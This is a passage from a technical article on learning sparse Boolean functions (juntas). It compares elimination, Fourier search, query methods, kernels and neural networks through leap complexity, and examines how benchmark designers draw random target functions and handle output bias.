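Gaussian elimination avoids this search. We again write bits as 0 and 1 and add them in the *two-element field*, where 1 + 1 = 0. A parity is then a sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, where aᵢ is 1 if xᵢ belongs to the parity and 0 otherwise. Each labelled example gives one linear equation in the unknowns aᵢ, and elimination solves the equations in time polynomial in n, however many variables the parity contains.

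Identifying the right parity takes very few examples. A wrong parity disagrees with the right one on half of all inputs, so it fits m random examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. There are about 2⁵⁰ wrong parities on 50 inputs, so with 55 examples the probability that any of them fits all the data is below 5%.

Majority isn't a parity, so its equations soon contradict each other. The standard remedy is to treat products of variables as extra variables. These must include products up to the function's degree over the two-element field, which is the degree Schmidt uses. Majority of five has degree 4, because it is the exclusive-or of the products of all ten triples and all five quadruples of its variables. AND of five variables has degree 5. A random table on five variables has degree 5 half the time and nearly always has degree 4 otherwise.

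On 50 inputs there are 251,176 products of up to four variables, counting the constant. Elimination treats each product as an unknown and needs at least as many examples as unknowns. It solves for all of them, so it does not benefit from having only five relevant inputs.

Mossel and colleagues combine Fourier search with elimination to get a faster algorithm for all juntas. They show that when one method fails on a function, the other does well.

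- **Balanced functions.** Suppose a function has no nonzero coefficients on sets smaller than t, including the empty set. Multiplying it by the parity of all k variables moves its weight to sets of size at most k − t. A function like this also has degree at most k − t over the two-element field. Undoing the multiplication adds only single variables to the formula, so elimination works with products of at most k − t variables. (If the function is itself the full parity or its negation, elimination solves it directly.)
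- **Unbalanced functions.** These have a nonzero coefficient on the empty set, which identifies no variables. Mossel and colleagues prove that such a function can't have all its coefficients on sets of size 1 to t − 1 equal to zero if t is more than 2k/3.

Fourier search up to size t takes about nᵗ steps. Elimination takes about n^(ω(k−t)) steps, where ω is the exponent for multiplying matrices, which in 2003 was known to be below 2.376. The two running times are equal at t = ωk/(ω + 1), or about 0.7k, so the worst-case running time is roughly n^(0.7k).

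The hard cases are balanced functions that have no low-degree coefficients and are far from linear. An example is the AND of some of the variables, combined by exclusive-or with all the others. Uniform sampling hardly ever produces such a function when k is large.

### Flipping one input at a time

A learner that can choose its inputs can estimate a variable's influence directly. It gets the label of a random input, flips that variable's bit and checks whether the label changes. The estimate is the fraction of trials in which it does. Flipping an irrelevant variable never changes the label, so a single change proves that the variable is relevant.

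If a variable has influence I, flipping it at m random starting points leaves the label unchanged every time with probability (1 − I)ᵐ. Keeping this probability to at most 1% for each of the five relevant variables is enough to find them all with 95% confidence. Majority has influences of 3/8, so ten starting points are enough. Each requires 51 queries, one for the starting point and one for each flipped bit, for a total of 510. AND has influences of 1/16 and needs 72 starting points. A typical random table needs seven, and parity needs only one because flipping any relevant variable always changes the label.

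The function on which correlation fails completely is the easiest one here, and a random truth table is easier than majority. A benchmark that compares a method using queries with one using random examples mostly measures the difference in their access to data.

Binary search avoids most of these queries. The learner finds two inputs with different labels, then takes one of them and flips half of the bits on which they differ. The new input's label must differ from that of one of the original two, which gives a new pair with half as many differences. With 50 variables, about six queries isolate a relevant one. Servedio notes that this approach learns any k-junta in time poly(n, 2ᵏ), including those that no known fast method can learn without queries.

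When training inputs come from a random walk, the learner sees neighbouring inputs without making queries. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* points out that the learner can then find a parity's variables in about n log k steps by recording which bit flips change the label.

### Trying every subset

Exhaustive search groups the examples by their values on each candidate set and rejects the set if any group contains both labels. This test uses the complete function, so it doesn't matter whether single variables carry information about the label or only large sets do.

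For parity, this takes little data. If a set omits any of parity's variables, its values are independent of the label, so the labels within each of its 32 groups behave like fair coin flips. With m examples, the probability that the labels agree within every group is at most 2^(32−m). With 58 examples, the probability that this happens for any of the 2.1 million wrong sets is below 5%.

On 50 variables there are at most 2.1 million × 2³² different 5-juntas, and any two of them disagree on at least 1/32 of all possible input strings. A wrong junta therefore fits m random examples with probability at most (31/32)ᵐ, and about 1,250 examples are enough to rule out every wrong one. For juntas with k relevant variables out of n, the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of juntas, which Ghoukasian and Kratsios bound by a constant times (2ᵏ + k log(en/k)). The 2ᵏ term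 comes from filling in the truth table and is usually the larger of the two. Adding irrelevant variables therefore increases the data requirement only slightly, although it greatly increases the number of variable sets to try.

Many benchmarks are small enough for exhaustive search. With eight relevant variables and 15 inputs, a setting Ghoukasian and Kratsios used, there are only 6,435 possible sets to check. If another method does worse than exhaustive search at this size, it isn't because the junta was too hard to find.

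### Kernels and the cost of fixed features

A kernel method predicts a label from the similarities between a new input and the training examples. This amounts to fitting a linear model on features fixed before training. The features can't adapt to the relevant variables, so the method never finds them. Instead, it has to be able to represent a parity on any set of variables, because any set might be the relevant one.

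Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, prove that any linear method with fixed features needs on the order of n^D examples to fit a function of degree D, wherever its relevant variables are. The degree is the size of the largest set of variables with a nonzero Fourier coefficient. Knowing that only k variables matter doesn't reduce this number of examples. All the example functions have degree 5, except for the 14% of random tables whose top coefficient is zero.

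The theorem is about squared error, but benchmarks usually report accuracy, and by that measure kernels are not equally bad on all four targets. A linear fit to majority of five, which is 3/8 times the sum of the relevant inputs, has a squared error of 0.30, but its sign is correct on every input. A kernel can therefore score perfectly on majority with far fewer than n⁵ examples. On AND, a constant prediction of "false" is already 97% accurate. The constant and first-order terms of a random five-variable truth table predict about two thirds of its rows correctly, but on parity they do no better than chance.

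### Why parity defeats methods based on averages

Correlation, decision trees and training on large batches all use averages over many examples. The *statistical query* model describes learners of this kind. In this model, the learner specifies a quantity that depends on an input and its label, and receives its average value to within some tolerance τ, without seeing individual examples.

Parities are very hard in this model because any two different parities are uncorrelated. A single query can be noticeably correlated with only a few of them, so its answer rules out few candidates. Mossel and colleagues apply a bound of Bshouty and Feldman, which implies that a learner making q queries must satisfy

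q / τ² ≥ C(n,k)

With a tolerance of 0.1, this means at least 21,000 queries to find five variables out of 50, and more than 10¹⁷ to find eight out of 1,000. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it uses exact equations from individual examples.

Gradient descent with limited precision faces a similar barrier on parities, needing a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. But the barrier doesn't apply to every network. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* cites a proof that small-batch training can efficiently learn parities on a network built to emulate another algorithm. Results about networks therefore have to assume an ordinary architecture with ordinary random starting weights.

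### Networks and leap complexity

An ordinary network can use first-order signal to find some variables and then use those to find others. Compare two functions of four variables:

- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄
- x₁x₂x₃x₄

Both have degree 4, so they are equally hard for kernels. (The sum isn't Boolean, since it takes values other than ±1, but the theory covers real-valued functions too.)

In a two-layer network, each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights start out random, with a typical size of 1/√n. A first-order term such as x₁ produces a large gradient on the weight for x₁ from the start. A product of k variables also produces a gradient on the weight for each of its variables, but that gradient is multiplied by the weights on the other k − 1, so its size is about n^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting a gradient of that size takes about n^(k−1) examples,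 for the same reason that detecting a correlation of size c takes 1/c².

When the network learns the sum, its weight on x₁ grows first. Once that weight is no longer small, the term x₁x₂ pushes the weight on x₂ almost as strongly as a first-order term would, and the weights on x₃ and x₄ then grow in the same way. The four-variable parity has no such sequence, so the network has to find all four variables at once.

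*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) turns this idea into a measure called *leap complexity*. For any ordering of the sets with nonzero Fourier coefficients, the leap is the largest number of new variables that a single set adds to those already seen. The leap complexity is the smallest leap that any ordering achieves. The sum above has leap complexity 1, and a parity of k variables has leap complexity k.

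Majority and AND have leap 1 because each of their variables has a first-order signal. The switch function also has leap 1, since we can list x₈₈₈ and then x₁x₈₈₈, which adds only x₁. The function that is true when its three inputs are equal has leap 2, because it has nonzero coefficients on pairs but none on single variables.

Given enough data, single-variable correlation with splitting recovers a function in full exactly when the function has leap at most 1. This is because fixing the variables found so far reveals a new one by itself exactly when some nonzero coefficient belongs to a set made up of that variable and none, some or all of those already found. The share of random tables the method recovers in full is therefore also the share with leap at most 1, which is 84% at k = 3 and more than 99.8% at k = 5.

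A typical random table has nearly full degree but a leap of only 1, which favours networks over kernels. At k = 5, the theory suggests that a network needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n, while a kernel needs on the order of n⁵ for a close fit. On parity, the network's advantage shrinks to a single factor of n. A benchmark of uniform random tables will therefore tend to show a large gap between networks and kernels without testing whether the networks can find variables that have to be learned together.

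### What is proved about leap

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary fully connected network, trained on a fresh example at each step, needs about n^(L−1) steps to learn a function of leap L, or about n steps if L is 1. The total running time is n times larger because each step updates weights for all n inputs. The conjecture treats the number of relevant variables as fixed while n grows. It implies that a parity of eight variables takes about n⁷ steps to learn, but that adding the parity of four of those variables to the target reduces this to about n³, and adding the full sequence of smaller products reduces it to about n.

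The evidence comes in several parts:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| With about n examples, a very wide two-layer network can learn a function on bits only if its leap is at most 1 | Proved in 2022 for a standard limit of wide networks and small training steps |
| Such a network can learn functions of leap 1 with about n examples | Proved in 2022 for almost all choices of real-valued coefficients |
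| Learners that only query correlations with the label need about n^L queries for functions on bits | Proved in 2023 |
| A network learns functions of leap L in about n^(L−1) steps | Proved in 2023 for normally distributed inputs, certain functions and a modified training procedure; conjectured for bits and ordinary training |

The modified procedure trains one layer at a time and keeps the weights from growing too large. To test ordinary training, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers of a 300-unit network together on 100 input bits. The target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 variables, so its terms introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables in turn. The test error stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next product, as the theory predicts. But this target is real-valued and was designed to have clear leaps, whereas a random truth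 table has nonzero coefficients on almost every set of its variables.

The theorem holds for almost all choices of real-valued coefficients, so it doesn't guarantee that a network can learn any particular truth table. There are only finitely many truth tables on k variables, and all of their coefficient lists could be among the exceptions.

Abbe and colleagues give an exception, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which has leap 1 but which the network can't learn in this limit. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves the function unchanged, so the network never learns to treat the two halves differently.

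The same reasoning applies to the switch function. If we swap x₃₇₅ and x₈₈₈ and negate all three relevant variables, the output stays the same. In the theorem's limit, the weight on x₁ starts at zero, and by this symmetry it must always equal its own negative, so it stays at zero. A real network starts with small random weights that break the symmetry, so it may still find x₁, but the theorem doesn't cover how long that takes. Random tables rarely have such symmetries except when k is very small. This is a reason to expect the result to hold for them, but it isn't a proof.

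Leap complexity also does not depend on the size of the nonzero coefficients. AND has leap 1 for any number of variables, but at k = 20 each of its first-order coefficients is about two in a million, and only one input in a million has the label "true". A training set of 100,000 random examples would probably not include that input. A random table on 20 variables has much larger coefficients, of about 1/1,000, but the learner still has to fill in a million unrelated rows after finding the variables. When k is large, a function with leap 1 may therefore still need an unrealistic amount of data to learn, even though a network can find its variables one by one.

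## Ways to draw the target functions

A benchmark designer can replace fair coin flips with other recipes, most of which take a dozen lines of code. The functions they produce differ greatly. The table gives average degree profiles and influences for eight variables (seven for the staircase). The staircase and parity-majority rows each describe one fixed function. The other rows are averages over all draws, so a designer can use them to check an implementation.

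| Recipe | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 and up | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform table | 0.4% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 21.9% | 63.7% | 0.50 |
| Spectrum dial, λ = 0.1 | 0.3% | 47.1% | 20.9% | 12.9% | 18.9% | 0.27 |
| Spectrum dial, λ = 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 93.1% | 0.81 |
| Decision tree, four levels | 6.3% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 0.25 |
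| DNF formula, five terms of three variables | 0.7% | 34.7% | 39.1% | 19.0% | 6.4% | 0.25 |
| Staircase | 0 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 63.3% | 0.57 |
| Parity on three, majority on five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 |
| Very wide random network | 22.6% | 36.1% | 17.2% | 8.7% | 15.4% | 0.21 |

In the last steps of every recipe, the designer fills in the 2ᵏ rows of the truth table, checks that each of the k variables has nonzero influence, and gives those variables random positions among the n inputs. Blum pointed out in *Open problem* (2003) that random positions make the problem no easier in the worst case, because a learner can always shuffle the inputs itself.

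Drawing the truth table uniformly at random takes only one coin flip per row. This choice favours learners that find one variable at a time and split the data on it, and it disadvantages kernel methods.

### A spectrum with a dial

A single parameter can move the weight from low degrees to high ones:

1. For every nonempty set S of the k variables, draw a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance λ^|S|, where |S| is the size of the set.
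2. In each row of the table, add up these numbers, each multiplied by the parity of its set.
3. Output the sign of the sum.

When λ is below 1, small sets get the largest coefficients, and when λ is above 1, large sets do.

To see what the sign does, suppose for a moment that the recipe also includes the empty set, with variance 1. The sums in two rows that differ in h variables then have correlation

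((1 − λ)/(1 + λ))^h

At λ = 1, the correlation between the normal variables for any two different rows is zero. Because the variables are jointly normal, this makes them independent, so their signs are independent fair coin flips and the result is exactly the uniform table. Neighbouring rows tend to agree when λ is below 1 and disagree when it is above 1.

Keeping the empty set makes the constant term too large relative to the other terms when λ is small. At k = 8 and λ = 0.1, it would put 31% of the final function's weight on the constant, and leaving it out reduces this to 0.3%. At λ = 1 the omission hardly matters. The functions are slightly closer to balanced than uniform tables, with 0.14% of their weight at degree 0 instead of 0.39%.

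Two jointly normal values with mean zero and correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. This rule gives the average influence directly, by taking two rows that differ in one variable. Applying it to every distance h and taking a Fourier transform gives the whole degree profile. For k = 8, without the empty set, the results are:

| λ | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degrees 3 to 6 | Degree 7 | Degree 8 | Average influence |
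|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 69.7% | 0 | 29.2% | 1.1% | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 47.1% | 20.9% | 31.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 11.0% | 82.2% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 37.2% | 28.8% | 31.5% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 10.7% | 13.1% | 75.4% | 0.94 |

These profiles differ from those of the sums before step 3. With λ close to 0, the sum is a purely linear function of the inputs, yet taking its sign moves 30% of the weight to degrees 3, 5 and 7. At λ = 0.1, the share at degree 1 falls from 70% to 47%. A designer who reports the variances in step 1 as the degree profile therefore misdescribes the function that was tested. The profile has to be computed from the finished truth table, which is easy with a fast Fourier transform on bits up to about k = 20.

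At small λ the functions are close to linear thresholds, so correlation, linear models and kernels do well. At λ = 0.1 a typical squared first-order coefficient is 15 times as large as in a uniform table, so correlation needs about a fifteenth as many examples. At λ = 10 correlation needs about six times as many examples as on a uniform table. Exhaustive search and methods that flip inputs don't rely on first-order signal, so they do better there relative to the others.

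At λ = 100, roughly half the draws are exactly the eight-variable parity or its negation. Gaussian elimination solves those immediately but does poorly on the others, so an average score over the whole batch would mix two problems. It is better to remove the exact parities or report them separately.

### Random decision trees

A random decision tree tests one variable at a time, and the value of each determines which variable it tests next. To draw one on k chosen variables, the designer fixes the number of levels D, assigns a randomly chosen variable to each internal node without repeating any along a path, and flips a coin to label each of the 2^D leaves.

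The average degree profile depends only on D. A leaf adds or subtracts 2⁻ᴰ in the coefficient of every set of variables on its path, and each path has C(D,d) sets of size d. The leaf labels are independent, so the squares add up to

expected weight at degree d = 2ᴰ · C(D,d) / 4ᴰ = C(D,d) / 2ᴰ

A random decision tree with D levels has the same binomial weight profile as a uniform table on D variables, even if the tree uses many more variables. A uniform table on k variables is the special case of a tree with k levels, which tests every variable on every path. By setting D separately from k, a designer can add relevant variables without shifting weight to higher degrees, which isn't possible with uniform tables.

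The variables in a tree also have unequal influences. The root variable has an average influence of 1/2, while a variable that appears only once, at the bottom of a four-level tree, has 1/16. A method that finds only the few strongest variables can therefore reach decent accuracy. Drawing targets as trees suits greedy tree learners. It also makes the targets easier for kernels than a uniform table on the same variables would be, because no coefficient has degree above D.

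*Learning random log-depth decision trees under the uniform distribution* (Jackson and Servedio, 2004) studies this model and two others. One of the others gives the two leaves under each bottom node opposite labels, which makes the function exactly balanced and shifts the profile up by one degree, to C(D−1,d−1)/2^(D−1). In the third, every tree up to a given depth is equally likely. Jackson and Servedio point out that this does not make every *function* equally likely, because some functions are represented by more trees than others.

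For all three models, an efficient algorithm can provably learn almost every tree from uniformly random examples, provided that the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of n. In a tree with D levels, every first-order coefficient is a whole multiple of 2^(1−D). If we fix the root variable to either value, the remaining tree has one level fewer, so all these multiples become even. If we fix some other variable, the random leaf labels usually leave at least one odd multiple. The algorithm therefore searches for a variable that leaves only even multiples when fixed, takes it as the root, and repeats the procedure on both halves. Once the remaining trees are shallow enough, it uses an older algorithm to learn them.

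So first-order coefficients and splitting are again enough for nearly every draw, although the coefficients have to be exact. No efficient statistical-query learner exists for decision trees in general, even with uniform inputs. Jackson and Servedio cared about this gap because an earlier proposal built ciphers from functions that are hard to learn when drawn at random. Their result rules out random trees of this depth as a source of such functions.

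### Random formulas and monotone functions

A *DNF formula* is an OR of several ANDs, called terms, such as (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₅). In *On Learning Random DNF Formulas Under the Uniform Distribution*, Jackson and Servedio (2006) draw t terms independently, each with w variables, and negate each variable with probability one half. Leaving out the negations gives a monotone function.

The term length needs some care. An input makes a given term true with probability 2⁻ʷ, so the whole formula is false with average probability

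(1 − 2⁻ʷ)ᵗ

A random formula that is an OR of t terms, each an AND of w variables, is false on about half of inputs on average when t is 0.7 times 2ʷ. For example, five terms of three variables make the formula false on 51% of inputs on average. With many more terms the formula is true on nearly all inputs, and with many fewer it is false on nearly all of them.

An earlier model by Aizenstein and Pitt picked each term at random from all possible terms. Each variable is then equally likely to appear unnegated, appear negated or be absent, so a term over 50 variables contains about 33 of them and is true on roughly one input in ten billion. A learner that always answers "false" would therefore score almost perfectly. Jackson and Servedio call this a natural model but not a particularly interesting one for learning.

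For random monotone formulas, their algorithm reaches any desired accuracy in polynomial time as long as the number of terms grows more slowly than n². With negations, their result requires the number of terms to grow more slowly than n^(3/2), and it guarantees a small error but not an arbitrarily small one. In both cases, the algorithm finds which pairs of variables occur together in a term, then combines the pairs into complete terms. Sellie (2009) studied how to recover the formula exactly in *Exact learning of random DNF over the uniform distribution*.

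These theorems concern formulas spread over all n inputs. A junta benchmark instead draws from a small pool of k variables, and a formula may not use all of them. With five terms of three variables drawn from a pool of eight, 61% of formulas leave out at least one variable. A method that correctly ignores a missing variable would lose points unless the designer recomputes the list of relevant variables from the truth table.

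In the opening table's example, 94% of the weight is at degrees 0 to 3, so correlation and other low-degree methods do well. Learners that output rules also do well because the target has a short rule.

Monotone formulas have even stronger first-order signals, because each variable's influence equals its first-order coefficient. They need more terms to be balanced. When each term has three variables from a pool of eight, formulas with five terms are false on 63% of inputs and formulas with nine terms on 51%. With nine terms, at least 45% of the weight is at degree 1. According to Servedio, it is folklore that a learner can recover any monotone k-junta in time polynomial in 2ᵏ and n by estimating these coefficients. A benchmark made only of monotone functions therefore can't test whether a method finds variables that lack a first-order signal.

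For up to five variables, a program can list all the monotone functions and pick from the list. There are 20 for k = 3, 168 for k = 4 and 7,581 for k = 5.

### Staircases

A staircase function introduces its variables in sequence. Abbe and colleagues use real-valued sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, but a junta benchmark normally needs outputs of +1 or −1. Taking the sign of the sum gives these outputs, and an odd number of terms ensures that the sum is never zero.

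For three variables the result is

f = (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₃)/2

Taking the sign adds a term, x₁x₃, that was not in the original sum. The sign of a sum of three ±1 values is their majority, so the new term comes from the formula for majority on three inputs, applied here to nested parities. For random inputs, the nested parities behave like independent fair coin flips, because each includes a variable that the previous ones don't. A seven-step staircase is therefore a majority of seven fair coin flips, which lets us calculate the profile in the opening table.

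That profile has 63% of its weight at degree 4 and up, nearly the same as the uniform table on eight variables. But all of the 9.8% at degree 1 comes from x₁, which has a coefficient of 5/16, so the other six variables have no first-order signal. A method that screens all the variables once by correlation would keep only x₁. A method that splits on x₁ and repeats the screening finds x₂, then x₃, and so on.

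Staircase functions strongly favor networks over kernels. Abbe and colleagues prove that if the number of steps grows slowly with n, a two-layer network needs only polynomially many examples, while every method with fixed features needs superpolynomially many.

A designer can raise a target's leap complexity by replacing each variable with the parity of a separate block of L variables. With blocks of two, the three-variable function above becomes a function of six variables, with 25% of its weight at degree 2, 50% at degree 4 and 25% at degree 6. The four coefficients are still ±1/2, but the learner now has to pick up two variables at a time, so the function's leap complexity is 2. This tests joint discovery more cleanly than a uniform table does. The number of relevant variables also grows with L, so a fair comparison needs a second target with the same number of relevant variables and lower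 leap complexity.

A staircase is the same function in every draw, with only its positions chosen at random, so twenty repeats measure variation in the training data, not among functions. Random coefficients on the steps can add some variety, but the designer then has to recompute the leap after taking the sign.

### Blum's challenge function

Random tables, trees and formulas are mostly easy to learn with enough data. Blum's 2003 problem concerns the juntas that are hard to learn. In its most demanding form, the goal is a polynomial-time algorithm that learns every function of log n relevant variables from uniformly random examples. Even an algorithm for log log n variables would count as a solution. In that case, there are few enough truth tables to try them all, so the only difficulty is finding the relevant variables.

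Blum remarks that learning is easy for most truth tables, including those picked at random, and that the hard ones seem to be "similar to parity functions, but not exactly." This remark distinguishes random tables from near-parities, though it may be another source of the idea that random juntas behave like parities.

The problem statement includes a candidate hard function, which Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton had proposed in 1993. It splits the k relevant variables into a group A with a third of them and a group B with the other two thirds, then computes

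(parity of A) XOR (majority of B)

A learner has two obvious attacks. It can guess the variables in A and cancel their parity, which leaves an ordinary majority. Or it can guess half of the variables in B and keep only the examples in which those bits are all 0. This fixes the value of the majority, apart from possible ties, and leaves a parity that Gaussian elimination can learn. The first attack takes about n^|A| steps and the second about n^(|B|/2). With the one-third to two-thirds split, both take about n^(k/3), and any other split makes one of them faster.

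If exactly two thirds of the variables go to the majority, their number is always even, so the majority can tie. At k = 8, using three variables for the parity and five for the majority avoids this. Majority of five has 70.3% of its weight at degree 1, 15.6% at degree 3 and 14.1% at degree 5. Multiplying it by a parity on three other variables raises every degree by three, so the product has the same shares at degrees 4, 6 and 8, and no weight below degree 4.

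No single variable correlates with the output here, so single-variable correlation finds nothing and greedy splitting has no basis for choosing a first split. The closest parity agrees with the function on 69% of inputs, compared with about 60% for the closest parity to a random table. A learner that can flip inputs easily detects the relevant variables, since those in A have influence 1 and those in B have influence 3/8.

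Some methods can learn the function easily at benchmark sizes. With 50 inputs, there are only 19,600 possible choices for the three variables in A. Fourier search needs to check 230,300 sets of four variables, and about 920 examples are enough for it. A network that fails on this target has therefore failed at something a short program can do. Blum recommends the function for testing heuristics because anyone can sample it.

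### Progress since 2003

Blum offered prizes, including $100 for learning all k-juntas in time n^(0.666k), $200 for n^(0.499k) and $1,000 for a polynomial-time solution to either of the two main questions. Gregory Valiant's n^(0.6k) algorithm, first published in 2012, is fast enough to meet the first of these targets. Servedio's November 2025 survey still lists it as the fastest, and Chandrasekaran and Klivans call substantially improving on it a major open problem.

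Valiant's approach reduces learning juntas to the *light bulb problem*, which is to find the one correlated pair among many random strings of bits. *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem* (2023) explains that the fastest known algorithms for learning juntas come from this reduction. To find a parity of t variables, the learner computes the parity of every set of t/2 variables. Two of these multiply to give the target parity, so multiplying one by the label gives a string that correlates with the other. Fast matrix multiplication finds this pair without comparing every pair.

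This reduces a Fourier search over sets of t variables from nᵗ steps to about n^(ωt/3), where ω is again the matrix multiplication exponent. The elimination step of Mossel and colleagues still takes n^(ω(k−t)) steps. The two running times are equal at t = 3k/4, which gives a total of n^(ωk/4), or about n^(0.59k) when ω is 2.37.

In October 2026, OpenAI lowered ω to 9/4, as Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. Putting that value into the formula lowers the running time to about n^(0.56k). Since ω can't be less than 2, faster matrix multiplication alone could at best reach n^(0.5k), just short of Blum's second target. All of these algorithms remain slower than the n^(k/3) attacks on the parity-majority function. For that function, Blum offered separate prizes of $100 for n^(k/4) and $500 for polynomial time when k is of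 order log n.

### Functions from untrained networks

An untrained neural network with random weights can also define the target function. The designer runs it on all 2ᵏ settings of the k relevant variables and records the sign of each output. The network must take only those variables as inputs, because the function would nearly always depend on any others it received.

Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled transformers and LSTMs in this way, mostly on strings of 20 bits, and estimated the sensitivity of each from 10,000 strings. The gap in sensitivity between the two architectures depended on how the weights were drawn. It was wide when the weights were drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. With the smaller weights normally used to start training, both had low sensitivity and the gap was narrower. So "a random transformer", like "a random junta", doesn't fully specify how the target functions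 were drawn.

Earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, discussed by Bhattamishra and colleagues, found that untrained feedforward networks also tend to compute simple functions. We can calculate the size of this tendency for a network with one very wide hidden layer, normally distributed weights and no biases, whose hidden units replace negative values with zero. Its outputs across the rows are jointly normal, so the arccosine rule from the spectrum dial applies. At k = 8, an average of 59% of a function's weight is at degrees 0 and 1, compared with 3.5% for a uniform table. The constant term alone has 23%, which corresponds to a 74-to-26 split between the two outputs, so a learner that ignores its inputs can be right on 74% of rows by always predicting the more common output.

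Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study sensitivity on individual strings instead of average sensitivity. They prove that, on long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many strings on which few single-bit flips change the output. Functions with too few strings of sensitivity zero, where no flip changes the output, occupy a region of the parameter space with zero volume. These functions include parities and dictators. A dictator's average sensitivity is only 1, but flipping the bit it copies changes the output on every string, so no string has sensitivity zero. Majority has exponentially many insensitive strings. Transformers learned it reliably in the experiments, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that it occupies a positive volume.

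This criterion can separate random juntas whose truth tables differ in a single row. A junta has an insensitive string only if some row of its truth table has the same output as all k of its neighbours. In a uniform table on eight variables, each row has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all its neighbours, so there is one such row on average, and about four tables in ten have none. The theorem puts those tables in the zero-volume region with parity but does not exclude the others. It concerns inputs of growing length, so it is a poor guide to benchmarks with a few dozen bits, where Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers can learn sparse parities.

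Functions drawn from random networks tend to favour learners with similar inductive biases. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe a Bayesian argument for this, in which we draw networks at random and keep only those that fit the training data. Functions that were common before this selection remain relatively common afterwards. Other researchers have found that, for a range of architectures, ordinary training produces roughly the same distribution of functions as this random sampling. Testing a transformer on functions drawn from random transformers therefore comes close to giving it the correct prior, an advantage that a decision tree doesn't have.

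### Can any recipe be representative?

A uniform draw over truth tables gives every table the same probability, but it is not free of assumptions, because uniformity depends on what is counted. On three variables, the 256 tables fall into 14 types if we ignore the order of the variables and any negation of inputs or output. Three-variable parity and its negation together come up 0.8% of the time in a uniform draw over tables and 7% of the time in a uniform draw over types. Counting decision trees, as Jackson and Servedio do in one of their models, gives another distribution, which also carries assumptions.

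Uniform tables assume that every function on the inputs is equally likely. Under that assumption, David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learners have the same average accuracy on inputs they haven't seen, because the known labels provide no information about the others. This suggests that a benchmark can't rank learners without assuming some structure in the target.

A junta benchmark does assume some structure. When only eight of 15 inputs matter, 128 different strings share each row of the truth table, so a learner that has identified the variables can label strings it has never seen. Methods can therefore differ in how well they find the variables. But the theorem still applies to rows that never occur in the training data. With m random examples, a given row is missing with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ, and a learner can only guess its output. For uniform tables with clean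 labels, the average accuracy of any method is therefore at most

1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ / 2

At k = 8, this ceiling is 82% with 256 examples and 99% with 1,000. It is about 93% for the 500 examples in Ghoukasian and Kratsios's comparison. Their method scored 69% and Espresso 65%, so most of both methods' errors come from failing to use the rows they had seen. At k = 15 with 4,000 examples, the ceiling is only 56%, so even a learner given the relevant variables in advance would look bad.

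The other recipes allow a learner to do better than guess on missing rows. If it copies the output of a row that differs in one variable, it will be right with a probability of one minus the average influence. That probability is 75% for the DNF recipe, 50% for uniform tables and 19% for the spectrum dial at λ = 10, where the learner should predict the opposite output. A preference for smooth or simple functions therefore helps with the DNF recipe, makes no difference with uniform tables and hurts with the spectrum dial at that setting. Uniform tables can't measure whether a learner has a useful preference of this kind, which is much of what people want to know about neural networks.

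A way of drawing juntas can still be right for a particular claim. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* uses random juntas to show that the hardcore lemma is close to the best possible. By this lemma, any function that is mildly hard for circuits of one size has a large set of inputs on which it is extremely hard for smaller circuits. Most juntas reach the lemma's limit, which shows that the loss in circuit size is unavoidable. Drawing juntas uniformly is suitable here because the claim is about most juntas.

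The parity-majority function or a staircase with higher steps would test whether a method can find variables with no first-order signal, whereas uniform tables at k = 8 hardly would. If the benchmark stands in for a real problem, the designer can estimate from the real data how well each feature alone predicts the label, then set the dial or the number of tree levels to match. The match is only partial, because many functions share the same first-order coefficients and real features are rarely independent fair bits.

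## Output bias and the distribution of inputs

A junta benchmark can be biased in its outputs or its inputs. *Output bias* means that the truth table has unequal numbers of 0s and 1s, which mainly changes how to interpret a given score. *Input bias* means that the input bits are 1 with a probability other than one half, which can determine whether a method finds the relevant variables at all.

### Filling the table with unequal odds

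Suppose that each row of the truth table is 1 with probability q, independently of the other rows. In ±1 notation, each output has mean 1 − 2q and variance 4q(1 − q). The parity of a nonempty set is +1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half, so the mean cancels out of every coefficient except the constant one. This leaves

variance of f̂(S) = 4q(1 − q) / 2ᵏ for every nonempty set S

The factor 4q(1 − q) is 1 for fair coin flips, 0.75 at q = 0.25 and 0.36 at q = 0.1. The expected weights at degrees 1 to k all shrink by this factor, and the lost weight moves to the constant term. The expected profile therefore keeps its binomial shape, apart from the constant term.

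Two neighbouring rows have different outputs with probability 2q(1 − q), which gives the average influence. For eight variables the results are:

| q | Accuracy of a constant guess | Weight at degree 0 | Weight at degree 1 | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
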